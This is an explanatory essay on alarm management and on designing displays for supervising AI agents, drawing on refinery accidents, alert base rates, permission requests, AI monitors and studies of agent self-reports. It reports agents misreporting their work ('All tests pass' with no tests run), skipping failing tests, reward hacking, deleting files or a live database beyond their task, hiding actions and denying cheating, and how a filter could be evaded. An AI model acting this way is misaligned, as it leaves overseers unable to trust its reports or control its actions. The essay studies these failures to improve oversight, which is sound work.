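The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the targets for one operator's console from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. All three set a target average of about one alarm every ten minutes, with roughly 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 allow at most ten alarms in any ten minutes, and the system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. Their target for stale alarms, which have stayed on for a day or so, is fewer than five, while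 EEMUA 191 allows up to ten. The EEMUA figures are from the third edition (2013). The fourth edition covers the same measures and, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), updates its terminology to match the latest standards.

Real plants have often been nowhere near these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations at the time with data from Matrikon, a supplier of alarm software:

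| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Standing alarms (still on) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Low / medium / high priority | 80/15/5 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 |

When more than a third of alarms are labeled high priority, the label hardly helps an operator decide which to answer first. The figures are at least 15 years old, and plants may have improved since.

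VanCamp (2016) says in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents, and that validating them requires more research on operators. They are a sensible place to start for someone supervising AI, but they did not come from that kind of work.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the staff kept one unit running while they tried to stabilise it. Liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there.

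*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK Health and Safety Executive, notes that the control system showed the valve as open when it was closed. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve light had indicated that an open valve was closed. The refinery's screens also lacked a process overview that could have shown more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds.

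The regulator also faulted the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. That decision gave the flood of alarms time to develop, so reducing the alarms would have addressed only part of the problem. In its 1997 report, HSE called for safety-critical alarms that stand out from the rest and for no more alarms than an operator can monitor. It also said that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on somebody answering an alarm. A 1998 research report for HSE concluded that alarm problems like Texaco's were widespread in industry.

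### Toledo, 2022

Twenty-eight years later, a similar overflow killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) records 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours around the accident, or about 52 every ten minutes, at a position that normally had one operator.

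The alarm flood began at about 7 a.m. on 20 September, after trouble in one unit led to an emergency shutdown. It continued for nearly 12 hours, with only two ten-minute breaks. At 5:41 p.m. an operator opened a valve to lower the level in an overfilling drum. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a gas-processing unit, where a tower filled up and overflowed into a second drum meant to hold fuel gas.

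That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It was high-priority and had its own colour, but the control room did not radio the workers outside until 6:17, after 55 alarms had arrived in seven minutes. The Morrisseys were draining the drum onto the ground when the vapour caught fire at 6:46. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas-processing unit into the fuel gas drum. It indicated where the liquid was coming from, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also "shelved" (temporarily hidden) the overflowing tower's two high-level alarms. One of the drum's two level instruments was calibrated for a different liquid, so its reading levelled off at about 67% while the drum was overflowing.

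The refinery's usual alarm figures gave little warning of the accident. Only 0.3% of ten-minute periods in February had more than ten alarms. The share was 0.7% on the day before the accident and 69% on the day itself. The 1% target in ISA-18.2 applies to at least 30 days of data, so a console could be in flood for seven hours in a row and still meet it. In a similar example from Hollifield, a week averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes but included two floods, with 252 alarms in 70 minutes.

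The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, such as for their length and peak rate. ISA said it intended to do so, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery now analyses its floods daily as well as monthly, and that its staff review every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

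The CSB also concluded that better use of standard techniques, such as suppressing repeated alarms, would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the overflow. Its own figures give some reason to doubt this. In the last 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times. Even if each had sounded only once, the operators would have received 27 every ten minutes, and EEMUA describes 20 to 100 in ten minutes as hard to cope with. Shutting the unit down, which the CSB also thought would probably have helped, seems the more dependable remedy.

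### Rare errors and mostly false alerts

A flood comes from a disturbance. An alarm can also fail on an ordinary day, simply because the condition it looks for is rare.

Suppose the insurer buys a checker, a second program that reviews each of the agent's decisions. It flags 90% of wrong decisions and only 5% of right ones. On an ordinary day, 300 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong:

- 270 alerts are true (90% of 300).
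- 485 alerts are false (5% of 9,700).

That makes 755 alerts, of which 36% are true. In general:

predictive value = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the checker catches, and *f* the share of right decisions that it flags.

Two supervisors sharing these alerts would each get about eight every ten minutes. That is eight times the target average but below the usual flood threshold. If the alerts arrived at random, about one in six ten-minute periods would still exceed that threshold. Each alert takes ten minutes to check properly, so the supervisors could check 96 a day and would have to ignore or guess at the other 659.

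Suppose a checker with the same error rates looks only for grave errors, such as refusing a family whose house is uninhabitable, and the agent makes ten such errors a day. The checker catches nine and raises about 500 false alerts, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are true. For half of its alerts to be true, it could flag only 0.09% of the other decisions, about 1/55 of its current false-alarm rate. Catching all ten grave errors instead of nine would barely change the share of alerts that are true.

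A checker with a low predictive value can still be useful. Reviewing all the alerts for grave errors would take about 85 hours a day, or nine and a half hours for each error found. An insurer might reasonably pay for that much work to keep a family housed, but the work would require about 11 handlers reviewing alerts from a queue. Two supervisors who received the alerts as alarms couldn't review them all, so this arrangement would only appear to provide the same protection.

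The alerts are also more useful counted by claim type than read one by one. Flood claims normally produce about 30 alerts a day. On the day of the new form, when the agent gets 120 flood claims wrong, they produce 122. Total alerts for all claims rise by only 12%, but flood alerts quadruple, and the difference should be clear within two hours. So the insurer should put single alerts in the handlers' queue and sound the alarm only when one type of claim produces an unusual number of them.

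### What false alarms do to people

People are less likely to answer an alarm that is often wrong. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If nearly all alerts about grave errors were false, supervisors who responded this way would ignore nearly every alert, including nearly every true one.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research showing that false alarms slow the response to real events, and studies of hospitals in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid. It also cites figures from Vectra AI, which sells security software, that network security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and say that 83% are false.

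Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids in 2007. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Designers sometimes treat this figure as a pass mark, which is risky when failures are rare. Faults are usually far more common in laboratory experiments than among the insurer's decisions. The insurer's checker judges 95% of all decisions correctly because it rightly leaves most of them alone, yet nearly two thirds of its alerts are false. A supplier who advertises "95% reliable" has therefore not shown that the alerts are worth answering.

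A likelihood alarm has several levels, depending on how probable a real problem is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms with people who did a tracking task while monitoring a display of numbers. They found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. Suppose the insurer's checker has a stricter setting that flags 20% of wrong decisions and 0.4% of right ones. This setting gives 99 alerts a day, of which 61% are true, and two supervisors can check close to that many. The other 656 alerts form a second level. Only 32% of them are true, but they include 210 wrong decisions, compared with 60 in the first level. If nobody has time to check the second level, most of the errors the checker flags will still be missed.

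### Remedies and what each can hide

The quickest way to reduce alarms is to fix the few that sound most often. At one petrochemical plant described in the Energy Institute's briefing, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Many such alarms "chatter", switching on and off because a reading hovers around the limit. A deadband stops this by keeping the alarm on until the reading is clearly back to normal, and an on-delay delays the alarm until the condition has lasted for a set time.

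Rationalisation goes further by having a team review every alarm against written principles and keep, change or delete it. Hollifield, who works for a company that sells this service, says it usually removes 50–75% of the alarms set up in a system. The petrochemical plant removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. Its average alarm rate fell by 26%, and the number of standing alarms fell from 30 to eight.

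Other methods work while the plant is running. Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. State-based suppression turns off alarms that mean nothing in the current state, such as low flow from a pump that is deliberately off. Each of these methods removes information, and so each can remove the sign of a failure:

| Remedy | How it could hide a failure at the insurer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
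| Rationalisation | The team deletes an alarm that has never sounded, and it was the only sign of a rare fault | Check each deletion against the failure table |
| On-delay of five minutes | The fraud service drops out for four minutes in every ten, so the alarm never sounds | Also count short interruptions |
| Grouping | "Payment problem" is already lit for late payments when money starts going to the wrong accounts | Sound again when a new kind of fault joins the group |
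| State-based suppression | Maintenance ends, but the software still has the fraud service marked as "in maintenance" | Take the state from a measurement, and set an expiry time |
| Prioritising | Every wrong flood decision has low priority, so nobody opens any of the 120 | Raise the priority when the count is unusual |
| Shelving | A supervisor hides a repeating alarm, then goes home | Set an expiry time, and list shelved alarms at handover |

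State-based suppression needs particular care because, if it relies on a command, it repeats the mistake behind the valve light. A record that a service has processed nothing for ten minutes is stronger evidence that it has stopped than a record that someone ordered it to stop.

The main screen should also show how many alarms are hidden and open a list of them. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the second edition of IEC 62682, has separate clauses on displays for alarms that are shelved, out of service or suppressed by design. VanCamp points out that suppressing a stale alarm reduces the count of stale alarms without changing the underlying condition. A manager with a target for alarm rates therefore needs to see the number of hidden alarms next to the rate.

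There is little experimental evidence for choosing among these remedies. In NUREG/CR-6691, published in 2000, the NRC varied how a simulator displayed alarms, how many it filtered out, and whether it suppressed the less important ones or gave them lower priority. Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each worked through 16 scenarios. No combination led to deficient performance, which is some reassurance that filtering did no obvious harm. But six crews are too few to reveal a small difference, and trained crews may perform adequately with a mediocre alarm system when the scenario lasts an hour and they know they are being observed.

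When suppressing and prioritising alarms would both work, prioritising is safer because the supervisor can still find the low-priority ones. That advantage nearly disappears in an alarm flood as large as Toledo's, because nobody has time to look.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Many AI agents stop and ask before they run a command, send a message or spend money. These requests resemble alarms because the work waits until a person responds. They also have the base-rate problem, because nearly all of them are harmless.

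Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. People can get into the habit of approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove this has happened, since careful users would also approve most requests if most were fine. Refusals are also weak evidence that users are reading the requests. If one request in 200 is harmful and a tired user refuses 7% at random, the user refuses many more requests than are harmful but stops only 7% of the harmful ones.

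A designer can learn more from how long people take to answer and whether they open the details. Someone who approves a £9,000 payment in one second has not compared the account number. The better remedy is to ask less often and to ask more specific questions. The insurer could let the agent make small payments to accounts that customers have already verified, and ask only when the account is new or the amount is large. The request should state the amount, the account and the reason the agent had to ask, because a supervisor cannot judge a payment from a prompt that reads only "Allow payment tool?"

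Some actions need a firm limit instead of a request for approval. The Health and Safety Executive's advice after Milford Haven applies to them. If a mistaken approval could ruin a customer, safety should not depend on one person reading the request correctly.

### When every request comes at once

A single event can trigger many requests for help at once, but staffing plans often assume that requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and driverless Waymo taxis held up traffic at some of the dark junctions. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and slow responses added to the congestion.

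Each request was reasonable, and on a normal day the cautious rule would have caused few problems. During the outage, many cars sent requests for the same reason at the same time. Waymo said it would give its cars information about the outage so that they could proceed more decisively, which replaces hundreds of separate requests.

The insurer could face a worse ratio. Suppose the agent normally refers 1% of claims to a person, or about 12 an hour. At ten minutes each, two people can just keep up. Then the service that supplies policy records fails, and the agent refers all 1,250 claims an hour. The two people would need 13 working days to clear the backlog from the first hour.

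So the software should detect that the referrals have a common cause and raise one alarm: "Policy records unavailable since 10:14; 200 claims waiting." The supervisor then makes one decision about all of them. The designer also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. Waiting is usually safe for a claim, but a car stopped in a junction may block an ambulance.

### When an AI monitor decides what people see

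If people cannot read all the alerts or requests, another AI can read them first and pass on the few that look serious. Anthropic did this for Claude Code in 2026 with an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In the company's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be a very low false-alarm rate for the insurer's checker, but it missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. This is much better than approving everything, though it might be worse than reading each request with care.

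People see a monitor's false alarms and can easily count them, but its misses stay hidden because nobody opens a case that the monitor has passed. The supervisor's screen can therefore show the fewest alerts when the monitor is missing the most errors. On an ordinary day, the insurer's checker raises about 30 alerts on flood claims. Suppose that on the day of the new form, the checker misreads the form in the same way as the agent and catches only 10% of the wrong flood decisions. It then raises 26 alerts, of which 12 are true and 14 are false. The number of flood alerts falls slightly even though wrong flood decisions have risen tenfold, and 108 wrong decisions go through unflagged.

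The remedy is for people to check some of the cases the monitor passed. In this example, 29% of the unflagged flood decisions are wrong, so a random sample of 40 would contain about 12 errors. The handler's random daily sample of flood claims already provides this check, as long as the handler can't see the checker's flags.

Sampling is also the only way to find out what share of errors the monitor catches. Suppose supervisors confirm 270 errors among a day's alerts and find none in a sample of 300 unflagged claims. The true error rate among unflagged claims could still be about 1%, or 92 missed errors a day, so the monitor may be catching 99% of errors or only 75%. The display should show that range and the number of unflagged claims people have checked.

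Conklin and colleagues propose a filter that also accounts for how busy the person is. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who watches a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices while helping to track other vessels. Some of the alerts are for faults that the crew cannot fix at sea, and some will never clear. The sailor learns to ignore the list, where an alert about a hidden intruder can appear next to one about an outdated printer.

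Their system would estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the body. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. It would also estimate the boat's exposure to attack, which rises when its communications are open. For each alert, the software would choose among four actions: handle and log it, show the sailor the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the case to experts on shore if the boat can reach them. Unimportant alerts would be less likely to interrupt the sailor when load is high, and more likely to when exposure is high.

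The separation matters because a simple "show less when busy" rule would hide the most when an intrusion could do the most damage. If the filter measured load by the number of changes on the display, an attacker could also keep a real attack off the screen by causing a burst of harmless activity. Conklin and colleagues leave the number of changes out of their measure partly for this reason.

Conklin and colleagues require two features. The system keeps every case it handled alone, so that somebody can audit the decision to hide it, and it periodically makes the sailor review a sample. These reviews are also meant to keep the sailor from trusting the filter blindly. The design has not been built. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the submarine's data predict how well a sailor reviews alerts, and they describe that claim as a hypothesis that could be false.

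The insurer could adopt the two requirements without the load estimate. Its supervisors' workload is easier to measure directly, from the number of alerts waiting and the age of the oldest. When the queue grows past what they can check that day, the software should hold the riskiest payments and show on the screen that it is holding them. If it instead raised the alert threshold without notifying the supervisors, the queue would shrink and they could not tell whether there were actually fewer problems.

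## Showing what an AI agent did: logs, summaries and the agent's own reports

A supervisor who opens an alert about a claim has to find out what the agent did with it. People chose what the panel at Three Mile Island would show, but an AI agent writes part of its own display, so one fault can corrupt both the work and the report of it. For example, an agent that copies the wrong account number will probably still report that it paid the customer.

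### Three records of one task

An agent can leave three records of a task: a plan, a log and a self-report. The agent writes the plan before the task and the self-report afterwards. The software that runs the agent records the log, which lists the actions the agent took, such as opening a file or calling a payment service.

Suppose the insurer's agent handles a flood claim for £4,200:

| Stated plan | Log | Self-report |
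|---|---|---|
| Read the form | Form opened | "Reviewed the claim form" |
| Check the policy | Policy record opened | "Confirmed that the policy covers flooding" |
| Run the fraud check | Request to the fraud service timed out | "Completed the fraud check" |
| Pay the customer | Payment call for £4,200 accepted | "Paid the customer £4,200" |

The self-report matches the plan but not the log, so a supervisor who read only the self-report would not know that the fraud check had failed. Where a trace mixes log entries with the agent's comments, the display should make it obvious which is which.

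The log shows that the bank accepted the payment call, but not who received the money. The agent could also remove entries if it can edit the log, so the insurer should store the log where the agent cannot write to it.

### How little of the work reports mention

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three records across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 actions. About 83% of the sessions used the same tool, Claude Code.

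A language model split each self-report into separate claims. Software then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or a command, a fixed rule searched the log for it. A language model acting as an adjudicator dealt with the claims that the rules could not place. The measure of omission was:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

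Across the 5,115 sessions with enough data, self-reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions.

This figure mostly shows that the reports are short. A typical session had 59 actions and a self-report with four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so the report could cover at most 7% of them. If an agent edited 39 files and reported all 39 edits in one sentence, the measure would count one action as mentioned and 38 as omitted. A good summary of 59 actions should leave most of them out.

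Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the self-report alone. They asked a language model to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. They then compared the list with the log using an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower when actions are missing or invented. The average was 0.20, so they describe about a fifth of the log as recoverable. The difference in length also explains much of this result. A list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 (2 × 4 / (4 + 59)).

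In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, its self-reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work than in other sessions. A supervisor therefore cannot reliably find these sessions by looking for incomplete reports.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Dropping a step may sometimes be reasonable, because an agent can learn something halfway through that makes the step pointless. How far agents departed from their plans had no relation to whether a developer later changed the agent's code.

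A self-report becomes misleading if it describes the abandoned plan. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each record to a sequence of six action types and calculated a repair index:

repair = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

A part of the report counts as found if the same types of action appear in the same order. The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero and 39% of sessions had a positive index, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index was higher in sessions where the agent's actions departed further from the plan (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

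Part of this rise comes from the formula. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index cannot be above zero. This maximum rises as the agent drops more steps, which makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks. The positive values in sessions with large departures are more convincing, because those reports could have matched the log instead of the plan.

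Six action types also describe a programming session only coarsely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that the agents intended to mislead anyone, or that the reports were wrong about the final result.

### "All tests pass"

Some claims had no support in the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, each of which either read files or searched the text of the test files. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the project's shared copy, but the last commands in its log only listed the changes.

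About a third of the claims in the reports were about outcomes like these rather than actions. Readers most need to check outcome claims, but a log of actions is often poor evidence for them. For example, a log can show that an agent edited a file but not that the edit fixed the bug.

This study gives no reliable estimate of how often such claims are false, because the adjudicator, which judged 35% of all claims unsupported, failed a check against human judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 99 of its verdicts with a person's, and the two agreed on only 56%. The adjudicator accepted 67% of these claims, while the person accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement.

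They therefore draw no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The person's figure doesn't estimate that rate either, because the 99 claims came from those that the fixed rules could not settle. The omission result is less affected, since a lenient adjudicator makes reports look more complete than they are.

### What users and incident records add

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures in what users had written. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 in which an agent had departed from what its user expected. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the team sorted into 23 categories. Five of them bear directly on what a display should show:

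| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Passed a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

In one post, a user described finding that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it had reported updating it. Another post described an agent that was told to make failing tests pass and instead marked them to be skipped.

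These shares measure what people complain about. The team also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between the number of Reddit complaints about a failure and the share of users who had experienced it. And people cannot complain about a false report they still believe.

The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. They considered some failures, such as reports of actions the agent never took, both severe and hard to notice. The users rated short written scenarios, so their ratings show what people expect to notice. Mittal and colleagues did not measure whether people would notice these failures in practice.

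In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 ways that interaction between a person and an agent broke down. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later work or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. The databases over-represent incidents that attracted publicity, so these counts do not indicate how common each problem is.

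Two incidents are useful test cases for a display. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, was tidying a user's desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user could not see which files it was removing. A log available only afterwards would have explained the loss without preventing it, so a display should list the files an agent is about to delete.

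### Cheating and unreported damage

Agents sometimes take a shortcut that satisfies a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, and has covered 20 models and 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

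The insurer cannot multiply 0.8% by 10,000 claims and expect 80 cases of cheating a day, because the scenarios test for cheating and many claims may offer no tempting shortcut. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario that shows how a finished task can hide damage. An agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A display based on the agent's account would have shown a completed task and more free space. Checking a log of deletions against a list of files in use would have exposed the damage.

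That was a test, but agents have also concealed things in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to avoid detection or hide what it had done.

Self-reports can also reveal damage. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then wrote that it had done so without permission, according to Wang and colleagues. Supervisors should therefore be able to read an agent's self-report, but a report that mentions no damage is weak evidence that there was none.

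Asking the agent afterwards what it did may not help. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on computer-security tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, and warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify. The remedy for a display designer is to show independent evidence of what the agent did, whether or not it intended to deceive.

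### A correct result from the wrong method

Even a true self-report and a correct result can hide a failure. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes their observations of a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used data from a single fly to represent all of them.

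By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

A researcher at the laboratory described a subtler error. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs and the chart looks plausible.

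Reading everything the agent did is seldom practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. In a working day, the insurer's two supervisors could read 32 such logs between them, while the agent settles 10,000 claims.

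A display can instead show a few quantities that would look wrong if the agent had used a bad method. The researcher studying the flies' leg movements first checked a chart of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so if they moved together, something had already gone wrong. The check was quick but would not have revealed a shift of one frame.

Suppose a storm floods 50 houses on one street, and the insurer's AI agent assesses one house and copies the decision to the other 49. The average payment might look reasonable, but a display that counted the policy records the agent had opened would show a supervisor one record for 50 claims.

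### Three studies of a browser agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies with 12 people in each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some knowledge of AI agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps, comments and screenshots.

The team began by watching people use the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In a task to order a pizza, the agent wrote that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

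The team then tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a mark beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was right:

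| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so chance could explain the differences. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and some sets may have been easier. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price there.

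For the last study, the team combined the specification with the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the answer met each requirement. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old display, and half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in this table:

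| Measure | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people detected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. Their accuracy rose slightly because they rejected fewer right answers. People who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, although chance could explain that difference too. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, but there were only 11 missed errors with each interface.

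The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The team prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly wrote in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. The ticks resemble the green "OK" light in the 1993 flight simulator, except that a tick could result from the agent's own statements.

Participants could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays. The study was also small, so it shows at most that the interface is not an obvious solution, and it does not prove that such interfaces are useless.

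### A clearer picture of the log

A trace display called VibeTrace has produced better results on a narrower test. Yan, Lei and colleagues designed it after interviewing 12 users of coding agents, who questioned how much they could rely on agents' summaries (*From Watching to Steering*, 2026). VibeTrace shows the log as a chain of actions, with an icon for each type of action and failed actions in red. Clicking an action opens its full record.

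Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, using VibeTrace for half of the questions and an ordinary text log for the rest. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds a question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the text log.

The questions pointed people to something specific, such as where an error had occurred or what had caused it, but a supervisor has to notice an error unprompted. The questions were also about the agent's actions, which the log records. Participants in the browser studies had to judge whether an answer was true, and the log may not contain the evidence for that.

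A similar display would reveal some of the insurer's failures better than others. It would show the timed-out fraud check in red, but a payment to a stranger's account would look normal.

### Linking claims to evidence

The insurer can redesign the self-report so that each claim leads to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend treating actions and outcomes differently. An action claim needs a link to the log entry for that action, while an outcome claim needs a link to whatever verified the outcome. If nothing verified it, the display should mark the claim as unverified. For the £4,200 flood claim, the supervisor might see:

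| Item | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checked | Policy record opened at 10:11 | Done |
| Fraud check completed | Request timed out; no result | Not done |
| £4,200 payment sent | Payment call accepted at 10:12 | Instruction accepted |
| Customer received the money | Bank's record not yet available | Unverified |
| Assumption | The account on line 6 belongs to the customer | Not checked |
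| Departure from the plan | The agent paid without a fraud result | Needs review |

The lines for assumptions and missing information matter because a log mainly records what the agent did. The agent guessed the aquarium's missing price, so there was no failed action to log. A supervisor who saw "Child's price not found; estimated" would know which figure to check.

Users have tested only some of these ideas, and mostly in combination:

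| Design choice | Evidence from users |
|---|---|
| Link action claims to the log | *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* included links to the trace in its final interface, which did not help people detect more wrong answers |
| Link outcome claims to the check that verified them | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich proposed this but did not test it on users |
| List assumptions and missing information | The specification design had the highest detection rate of the three summaries, but the final interface brought no gain |
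| Show departures from the plan | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich proposed this but did not test it on users |
| Draw the log and mark failed actions | Yan and colleagues found faster and more accurate answers to direct questions |

The case for linking outcome claims to checks rests on reasoning rather than experiments, but it is still strong. Someone who reads "All tests pass" currently has to search the log to learn that no tests ran, and a display could show that immediately.

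An agent that links its own claims to log entries can attach a false claim to an irrelevant entry. Using another AI model to make the links is also risky. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's check, the adjudicator, a small model from 2025, accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person judged unsupported. A display that showed its verdicts as green ticks would have ticked those 37 claims. A newer model may do better, but the insurer should compare about a hundred of its verdicts with a person's before relying on it.

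Fixed rules are safer for facts that a record already contains. Software can copy the amount and the account number from the payment call, and the fraud result from the fraud service's own record. The agent then has to write only the parts that no record contains, such as why it considered the damage covered. The display should label that text as the agent's explanation. It should also show any permission the agent received, because a supervisor needs to know whether a person approved the payment.

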